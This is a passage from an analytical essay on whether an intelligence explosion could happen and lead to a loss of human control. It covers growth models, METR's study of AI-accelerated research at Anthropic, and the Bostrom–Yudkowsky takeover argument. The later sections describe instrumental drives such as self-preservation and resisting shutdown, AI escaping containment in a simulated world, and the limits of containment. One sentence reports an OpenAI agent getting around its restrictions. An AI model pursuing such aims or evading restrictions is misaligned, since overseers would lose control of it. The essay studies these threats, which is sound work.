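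Anthropic has started to do the last of these on its own. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next, and that it has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. The post also reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. His reason is that AI systems can't yet create their own successors but may soon be able to. The post objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, and that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

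None of this refutes Chalmers's argument, because its conclusion already allows for prevention. He doubted only that prevention could succeed indefinitely, and limits that rise as safeguards improve are meant to delay superintelligence, not to rule it out. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

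Amodei now makes a similar calculation. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. To widen the lead, they favoured measures including tighter export controls and faster progress in American AI. Qian notes that this progress would come partly from recursive self-improvement.

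## Whether the growth could be fast enough

If Chalmers's proportionality thesis is true, machine intelligence will eventually pass every level, but the thesis doesn't imply when. Anyone who expects a singularity within decades, let alone months, also has to explain how fast machines will improve and why that pace would last. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. Since he wrote, researchers have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, so the dispute is now partly empirical.

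### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that starts at 1 and is initially growing by 0.1 a year could grow linearly, exponentially or hyperbolically. With linear growth, it keeps adding 0.1 a year. With exponential growth, the yearly gain is proportional to the quantity's size, so the gain doubles when the size doubles. With hyperbolic growth, the gain rises faster than the size. In the simplest case, the gain is proportional to the square of the size, so it quadruples when the size doubles.

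| Growth | Equation | After 2 years | After 5 years | Reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dx/dt = 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.50 | after 9,990 years |
| Exponential | dx/dt = 0.1x | 1.22 | 1.65 | after 69 years |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = 0.1x² | 1.25 | 2.00 | after 9.99 years |

The hyperbolic quantity takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and becomes infinite after ten years. The doubling time also halves repeatedly in Solomonoff's speed explosion. After two years, however, the three quantities are still within about 4% of each other, so someone with slightly inaccurate measurements could not tell which curve the growth was following.

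### Bostrom's equation

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a simple equation for the speed of an intelligence explosion:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence.

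Bostrom's worked example, which Thorstad examines, starts with a system whose intelligence, I, is 1. Until then people have applied a constant effort, c, and the system's capacity has doubled every 18 months. Bostrom takes this to be roughly what Moore's law and better software had achieved together. A constant effort can produce steady doublings only if each extra unit gets easier as the system grows, so he sets recalcitrance at 1/I. Now the system joins in the work, with an effort of cI, which equals the human effort at the start and grows with the system's intelligence. The total effort is c(1 + I), and dividing it by 1/I gives

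dI/dt = c(I + I²).

Because human effort alone doubled the system's capacity every 18 months, c is ln 2 / 18, or about 0.0385 a month. With t in months, the solution is

I / (1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18).

When intelligence has doubled, the left side is ⅔, which gives t = 18 × log₂(4/3), or about 7.5 months. Intelligence reaches ten times its starting level after 15.5 months and a thousand times after 17.97, some 19 hours before the end of month 18. At month 18 the right side equals 1, which the left side cannot reach for any finite I, so intelligence becomes infinite. Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and he thinks one or the other is highly likely. His example takes 18 months and so is moderate, though nearly all of the growth happens on the last day.

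The result depends heavily on recalcitrance. The next table keeps the effort at c(1 + I) and changes only how difficulty varies with intelligence.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Growth in the long run | First doubling | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = c(I + I²) | Hyperbolic | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Constant | dI/dt = c(1 + I) | Exponential | 10.5 months | 13 years |
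| Rises with I | dI/dt = c(1 + I)/I | Linear | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

If recalcitrance is constant, the growing effort produces exponential growth. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and the system gains the same amount each month. The two cases reach their first doubling only eight months apart, but they reach a thousandfold gain more than two thousand years apart. A forecaster therefore needs to know how recalcitrance behaves at levels of intelligence far above today's, where nobody has measured it.

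### The population forecast for November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the growth of the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite in November 2026. The actual population that month was a little over eight billion.

The forecast was reasonable given the figures of its time, and it remained so for some years. On a simple hyperbola, population is inversely proportional to the time left before the final date. Thorstad gives a population of 1.6 billion for 1900, about 127 years before that date. The curve therefore predicts 3.9 billion for 1975, 52 years before the date, and the actual figure was 4 billion. So the population was still growing hyperbolically fifteen years after the forecast. For 2000 the curve predicts about 7.5 billion, but the actual population was only about 6 billion. In 2019 the United Nations projected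 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad uses von Foerster's population curve to explain why a singularity needs *sustained* growth. A forecaster who had shown that AI was growing hyperbolically would still need a reason to expect this growth to continue as intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Von Foerster's curve failed because people began to have fewer children, which nobody could have predicted from the curve.

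### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who defend the claim of fast growth, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Few claims, he says, are as extraordinary as growth that stays exponential or hyperbolic until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. Defenders must therefore do more than show that such growth is physically possible or offer a few suggestive considerations. He then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

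Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, so that the remaining fish are the ones hardest to catch. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry made up for an eighteenfold drop in research productivity with more people and money. Thorstad thinks handing the research to machines would not solve the problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

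Bottlenecks also limit growth. If a tenth of the time a process takes cannot be reduced, the process can never become more than ten times as fast. Speeding up the other nine-tenths by a factor of ten makes the whole process 5.3 times as fast, and a factor of a hundred makes it 9.2 times as fast. For AI, the part that cannot be sped up might be mining materials, building factories or supplying electricity.

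Growth also faces physical and financial constraints. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more energy, which overheats the chip, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. The transistors on the best chips were already only about ten times as wide as an atom when Thorstad wrote.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

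The evidence on performance depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess players' Elo ratings, for example, are designed so that a lead of 400 points always means odds of about ten to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites defenders to supply a measure that rises exponentially, and says nobody has offered a plausible one. METR's time horizon is now a candidate. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes humans, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of this measure and gets a roughly straight line, so the horizon itself has grown exponentially. But a model that can do tasks twice as long is not obviously twice as intelligent, and Thorstad could fairly ask for an argument that it is.

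### His case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is a single observation, which can't support the proportionality thesis, a claim about every stage of a long process. The observation also comes from the earliest days of computing, when diminishing returns were least likely to appear because no one had yet used up the easy ideas or met a bottleneck. The comparison also depends on treating intelligence as skill in design, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer.

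Thorstad also examines Bostrom's other reasons. Some are plausible but too weak to justify expecting superintelligence: engineers might quickly simplify the first emulated brain, a program might read the whole Library of Congress, or hardware might improve. Thorstad points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress. Other reasons only restate the hope for fast growth. For example, Bostrom suggests that a single clever software insight might be all that is missing, but offers no evidence that it is.

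Most specifically, Thorstad objects to the history in Bostrom's worked example. Bostrom assumes that computing capacity doubled every 18 months under constant effort, but effort in the semiconductor industry rose eighteenfold. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's model would not give even exponential growth.

Thorstad is right that the effort needed for each *doubling* went up, but his conclusion doesn't follow for hardware, because Bostrom's equation uses the effort needed for each additional *unit*, which went down enormously. With capacity doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, the industry added about three million times as much capacity a year in 2014 as in 1971, with eighteen times the effort. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense therefore fell, though a little less steeply than 1/I. With the corrected rate in place of 1/I, intelligence in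 his equation becomes infinite in about month 23 instead of month 18.

The example's weak point is that it treats hardware capacity as intelligence. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, and the quality of design work depends on intelligence, then in the long run effort grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty. Defenders can reply that twice as many chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, even if none of them is more intelligent. How much these researchers could achieve depends on what else they need, which is the subject of most of the recent debate.

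### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, distinguish three ways AI could help improve AI. It could develop better software, including training methods and data. It could design better chips. With robots, it could also produce more chips, from mining the materials to running the factories.

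The loops differ in speed. Training a new leading model takes about three months. New chip designs take many months to reach mass production, and building a new factory takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can watch their own staff do it. They expect AI to take over chip production last, because that requires advanced robots. This order allows three possible explosions: one from software alone, one from software and chip design, and a "full-stack" explosion from all three.

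Whether progress speeds up after AI has taken over a loop depends on how much output rises when input doubles. Suppose AI does the research on software, so that research effort grows in step with software efficiency. If doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the one before. The preferred estimate for software is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of input, but the range, from 0.4 to 3.6, includes both acceleration and slowdown. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take roughly nine times as long as the first. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before, and growth soon slows to almost nothing.

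Davidson and colleagues accordingly estimate about a 50% chance that a software explosion would accelerate. Their estimate rises to 75% for software and chip design together and 90% for the full stack, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and war. They estimate that each doubling of hardware research yields about five doublings of computing per dollar, a much higher return than for software. Thorstad's own figures for Moore's law give about the same ratio, since research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while capacity doubled about 21 times. So ideas for better chips did become harder to find, as he argues, but not fast enough to stop a loop in which research effort grew along with computing capacity.

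Their estimates also give some idea of how far off the physical limits are. They measure progress in *effective compute*, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. Better software could raise it by about 13 orders of magnitude, better chips by another 6, and a larger number of chips by another 5. Capturing all the sun's energy from space could add 9 more. In recent years, a gain of three orders of magnitude has produced a jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. At that rate, software alone could supply about four such jumps. Thorstad is right that any growth of this kind must end, but on these estimates the limits are too far away to rule out a very large change first.

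### The argument about computing power

The software explosion is the most sudden of the three, and the one that a shortage of chips could prevent. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests on large models use many chips. If ideas and experiments are strong complements, meaning that neither is much use without the other, a million artificial researchers with a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

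Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what such an explosion would require. They use elasticities, where an elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% rise in an input raises the output by 0.5%. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms in two ways. They do so directly, since past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder, and they do so through AI, since better algorithms make more capable models, which do better research. Growth speeds up without any more people or computers if

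direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on research) > 1.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the direct effect is 0.3, the effect of algorithms on capabilities is 0.8 and the effect of capabilities on research is 0.5. The total is then 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, and progress fizzles out. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, the effect of capabilities on research rises to 1 and the total to 1.1, so progress sustains itself. A total of exactly 1 gives exponential growth. Bottlenecks reduce these effects as AI improves, so growth that sustains itself for a while may stop doing so. Cunningham and colleagues list five candidate bottlenecks: human labour, computers for experiments, computers to run the AI researchers, computers for training, and data.

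Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how close AI progress was to sustaining itself in September 2026. They calculated that it would do so if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since the arrival of coding agents, the gain had been about 9% per point. Over ten points, a 9% gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive, while the threshold is about 4 times. By this estimate, progress was not yet self-sustaining, but they think the gain per point has been rising and may reach the threshold soon.

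The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and extrapolating from engineering to research as a whole is contentious. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's November report, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour and labour is only one of the inputs, which is the bottleneck Thorstad describes.

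Kwa argues for a larger effect in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. If they used to spend half their time coding, and every result needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. The eightfold rise suggests that the proportions are not fixed, and Kwa infers, under standard economic assumptions, that researchers became more than twice as productive. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree. One reader replied that people could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before, in which case much of the extra code adds little.

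### METR's study of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to argue from public models and companies' own statements. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen key staff. On 5 November, it published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the company made as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the two years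 before it. The inclusion of unreleased models matters to the result because, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data from public models alone could also fit a single sudden jump, with the same pace before and after it.

METR is confident that training compute, which was already growing, did not start growing faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports METR's estimate, which METR calls very uncertain, that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

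These findings bear most directly on two of Thorstad's reasons. If good ideas for improving models are getting harder to find, Anthropic has so far more than made up for it. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in its latest view. A year is also a short time compared with the many rounds of self-improvement Thorstad has in mind.

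The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person need not be a gain for the company. Still, the staff's estimate and a twofold overall speedup could both be right, because the work that AI doesn't speed up is a bottleneck. If a little over half the work goes twelve times faster and the rest goes at its old speed, the whole goes twice as fast.

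METR itself points out weaknesses in the study. The index consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement more than Thorstad's standard of extraordinary evidence would allow.

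### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Another sign of acceleration is the steep fall in loss, measured as log-perplexity, that OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows for 2026. Mowshowitz observes that the loss had hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. After such a flat stretch, even an ordinary recovery would look dramatic. OpenAI's models did improve a great deal in those years, but through reasoning and other training after pretraining, which the loss does not reflect. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into units after GPT-4, and that the graph may not correct for the change.

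The fall still counts against a simple version of Thorstad's claim that ideas run out, since researchers found large improvements in a method that looked exhausted. It is weaker evidence about feedback from AI, because OpenAI credits that feedback with only a smaller part of the gain. Pachocki thinks that could change quickly. He points to deep learning's long history of simple insights that everyone missed for years, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Thorstad's supply of ideas would then still include plenty of easy ones that people had failed to notice.

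### Testing AI as a researcher

A company's overall pace combines the work of people, machines and computers. To judge what AI contributes by itself, we have to look at how well it performs on single research tasks.

The results are best where the problem is well defined. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement when choosing goals. If AI lacked this judgement, which researchers often call "taste", human labour would remain a bottleneck however quickly machines did everything else.

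METR compared AI with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% of improvement, most of it on ideas that fail. Starting from the record of March 2026, six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 a run, enough for about 4% at the human rate. GPT-5.5 managed about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle but that many were not very original. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the figures are more useful as a record of the trend than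 as a limit on what AI can do.

Even a test like this may overstate AI's abilities, because it counts only what a computer can score. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizon had predicted. This is close to Thorstad's claim that intelligence lags behind what drives it, except that the comparison is with benchmark scores rather than transistors. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same possibility when they separate "narrow" abilities, which help to optimise AI, from the "broad" ones that matter to the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate while broad ones did not, although that would be enough to keep the software loop going.

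### A faster pace and an ever-rising pace

METR's doubling is good evidence that AI research has sped up and that AI is a large part of the reason. Hyperbolic growth would also require each gain in ability to raise the pace further.

AI progress has sped up before without this happening. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability, and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures had accelerated. The fourth, in which models get five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, had not. For those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for the reasoning models that began to appear in 2024. On the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a steeper straight line means faster exponential growth, which never becomes infinite.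 But Epoch AI adds that several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so a hyperbola can't be ruled out. The data also come mainly from programming and mathematics.

Not every jump in progress comes from feedback. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the unusually large advance in Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as saying that its researchers made the underlying discoveries "without significant aid from the AI models available at the time". METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. People occasionally discover something important, such as reasoning models, and progress then speeds up for a while.

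Growth in training compute, which came from outside the loop, also contributed to Anthropic's growth in 2026, although METR ruled out that the compute was growing faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining only if it continues with a fixed number of people and computers, and no leading laboratory has tried to work under those limits.

The two explanations predict different things. If progress at Anthropic is hyperbolic and its pace doubled in about a year, the next doubling should take less than a year, and the one after that even less, without any extra growth in computing power. If the company has moved to a steeper straight line, its pace should settle at around twice the old one. Data up to October 2026 contain only one doubling, which fits both explanations.

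## From superintelligence to loss of control

Even if the growth turned out to be fast enough to produce a superintelligence, people might still control it, as they do in Good's story of the docile machine. Anyone who predicts loss of control therefore needs further premises. Thorstad reconstructs the best-known argument, which he credits to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. With the role of safeguards spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

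1. Power: a superintelligence could overcome any human opposition.
2. Orthogonality: a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, including goals that take no account of people.
3. Instrumental convergence: whatever the goal, it usually helps to acquire resources and to avoid shutdown.
4. Failure of safeguards: people will neither give the system suitable goals nor manage to restrain it.
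5. So people will lose control of it.

The argument for an intelligence explosion mainly supports the first premise. The other three could be false even if machines became as intelligent as Chalmers expects. If each premise is 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24%.

### From intelligence to power

Bostrom (2012) wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* that the first superintelligence might obtain a "decisive advantage" that would let it shape the future according to its own preferences. He calls such an agent a singleton, meaning that it has no serious rivals and can set policy for the whole world. Whether the first superintelligence gains this advantage depends largely on the speed of the intelligence explosion. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would be 67 million times as capable if ability doubled every week, but only 1.4 times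 as capable if it doubled every year.

Thorstad thinks doubts about fast growth also weaken the argument for catastrophe, because slower growth gives rivals time to catch up and people time to react. He also disputes Bostrom's expectation that a superintelligence would have "cognitive superpowers". Defenders of the argument have to show that such a system would be both able and motivated to cause a catastrophe.

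The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, question the step from intelligence to power more generally. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without having any say in how the tournament is run. People today have far more power than their ancestors did thousands of years ago because they have better knowledge and tools, although their brains are much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be transformative in the way that electricity and the internet were. In a diagram described in the essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they compare two views of the path to loss of control. On the view they reject, more capable systems more or less automatically become more powerful, so all the effort goes into controlling powerful systems. On their own view, institutions,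 incentives and regulation can keep a capable system from becoming powerful.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It also rejects their view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. The historical comparison does not clearly favour either side. If knowledge and tools made people powerful, a machine that starts with all of humanity's written knowledge and access to its tools does not need thousands of years to catch up. It also does not need to seize power if companies and governments give it bank accounts, factories and authority because their competitors are doing the same. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence is not enough for power, but this is reassuring only if people withhold the power, and they will often have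 commercial and military reasons not to.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill is as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing diseases. He allows for some exceptions, such as that a very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

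The orthogonality thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, no discovery could by itself give a machine a new goal. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes the thesis as a narrower version of Hume's separation of reason from morality. Bostrom points out that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate people by themselves. A machine could have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or be highly intelligent without ever forming them.

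Bostrom illustrates the difference between intelligence and rationality with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit argues that this is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be a brilliant planner, and that a machine's skill at planning is what matters for predicting its behaviour.

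Immanuel Kant, by contrast, held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Chalmers argues that if Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, we could expect a "morality explosion" alongside the intelligence explosion. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He also notes that Kant may have had in mind a kind of rationality that already includes morality, and that a machine could be very intelligent without that kind of rationality.

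Another objection is that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. An intelligence explosion is supposed to produce minds that surpass people at almost everything, presumably including reflection on what is worth wanting, but the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill in choosing means. A mind that could reflect on its goals might conclude that calculating the decimals of pi forever was pointless. Defenders can answer that a mind can understand a reason without being moved by it, just as a historian may thoroughly understand a crusader's values without sharing them.

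Even if Kant was right, a moral machine might refuse orders it thought wrong, or overrule people for their own good. The Kantian view gives some reason to expect that a superintelligence would do less harm, but no reason to expect that people would stay in control of it.

The more serious weakness of the second premise is that it concerns only what is possible. Even if a superintelligent machine could have almost any goal, AI developers do not choose goals at random. Bostrom acknowledges that his thesis does not show how hard it would be to give a machine a particular goal, though he suspects that the goal of calculating pi would be easier to build in than the goal of promoting human welfare. The thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. To show that bad goals are likely, one also has to argue that developers' methods are unreliable.

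### Why almost any goal might lead to conflict

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis explains why even a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi might be dangerous. Some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The machine could calculate more digits with more computers and none if it were switched off, so it might try to acquire computers and prevent people from switching it off.

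The machine can pursue these aims without a survival instinct. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return. Few people have any urge to file one, but most do because trouble with the authorities would interfere with their other goals. Eden argues that the danger comes from indifference rather than malice, and gives the example of the sea mink, which hunters drove to extinction without intending to.

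Modest goals do not obviously remove the problem. According to Bostrom, a machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made them correctly, since each check would slightly raise the probability of success. This follows only if the machine's goals attach no penalty to further checks. If each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the tenth check is worth a billionth as much as the first, so even a tiny penalty per check would soon make the machine stop.

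The thesis has other, more important limits. An agent has a reason to preserve itself only if its goals extend into the future, and a system whose only goal is to answer the present question gains little from existing next year. A system whose goals include shutting down when told to has a reason to comply. Bostrom also notes that agents with rivals of similar power may not find it worthwhile to accumulate resources, and that nobody yet fully understands how such rivalries would affect their aims. His most alarming example, unlimited expansion into space, involves a singleton, which has no such rivals. The third premise therefore depends largely on the first.

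The September incident at OpenAI is small-scale evidence for convergence, since the agent got around its restrictions to seek help with its task. It doesn't show that the agent had a lasting goal of its own, because training that rewards finishing tasks could produce the same behaviour.

### Chalmers's constraints on values and on contact

Chalmers divides the ways of preventing a bad outcome into internal constraints on an AI's design and external constraints on its relations with the world.

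One internal constraint is to build systems that answer questions or carry out set tasks but have no goals of their own. Chalmers thinks this might be a useful first step but would not last, because someone would eventually build autonomous systems. He therefore concentrates on values. A system based on a human brain would probably start with human values, which have faults but which people at least understand. For other systems, developers would have to supply the values. They could program the values directly or, if the system learns, reward the behaviour they want, though rewards would give them less control over the result.

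Deciding which values to give a machine is also hard. A machine that wanted human desires to be satisfied might change the desires instead of satisfying them. A machine that valued the same things as people might compete with them for those things. If it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, Chalmers would not expect people to survive in the long run. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it matters more that machines obey the law than that they share human values. Chalmers doubts that a much more powerful system with different values would have any reason to obey.

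Values would also have to survive every step of an intelligence explosion. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. Suppose that each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its values intact. The chance that they survive all 49 generations is then about 61%. At 95% per generation, it is only 8%. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent and constant, which may be too pessimistic. If Bostrom is right that agents have reason to preserve their goals, a machine with good values would work to pass them on, and its more intelligent successors might do so more reliably. But a machine with bad values would have the same reason to preserve them, so the early generations matter most.

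Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that a system and all its successors will remain benign. Chalmers considers this an ideal to aim for but doubts that the first systems beyond the human level will come with such a proof. He also suggests a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first systems have a strong aversion to creating successors. People could then study each generation before allowing the next.

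As an external constraint, Chalmers proposes creating AI inside a simulated world and observing it there before giving it access to the real one. He calls a perfectly sealed version a "leakproof singularity" and concludes that it is impossible, or at least pointless, because observing the system lets some information out, and a system that had no effect on people would be of no use to them. He thinks a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, but he considers the method imperfect but worthwhile for earlier and weaker systems. If the systems were conscious, switching off the simulation could amount to genocide, so he suggests slowing it down instead.

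These constraints would work best before the explosion has gone far. They are weak partly because, as Chalmers notes, many of them would slow progress or limit what the systems can do, which gives competing developers a motive to ignore them.

### The halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no safeguard can, even in principle, examine every possible program and input and always decide correctly whether running the program will harm people. Their proof relies on Turing's 1936 result that no program can solve the halting problem.

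The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In many cases this is easy. A program that counts down from ten will stop, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number will not. But suppose a program tries one combination of positive whole numbers after another, and stops only if it finds some for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, with n greater than 2. A beginner could write this program in a few lines, yet nobody knew whether it would ever stop until the 1990s, when Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, which implies that it never will.

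To see why no general method exists, suppose that someone had written a program called HALTS that always gave the right answer. A programmer could then use it to write another program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

- Ask HALTS whether P stops when its input is its own text.
- If the answer is yes, run for ever. If the answer is no, stop.

When CONTRARY is given its own text, it runs for ever if HALTS predicts that it will stop, and stops if HALTS predicts that it will run for ever. HALTS is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

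Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm. For any program T and any input, one can write a new program that first runs T where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To apply the result to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

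### What the theorem leaves open

The proof concerns a method that works for all programs, but *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that engineers need to check particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is clearly predictable.

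One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples now illustrates how particular cases of a problem can be solved even when no general method exists. Among simple machines with a given number of internal states, a "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case, which was open when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote.

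The theorem also rules out only a checker that makes no mistakes in either direction, because Alfonseca and colleagues require the control procedure to allow a program to run if, and only if, it is harmless. A more cautious checker could refuse to run any program it could not show to be harmless. It would refuse the program built around T, and no contradiction would follow. It would also block some harmless programs, including those in which T never stops. A checker that blocked everything would be safe but useless. The theorem has no bearing on how much useful work a cautious checker would let through, which is what matters in practice.

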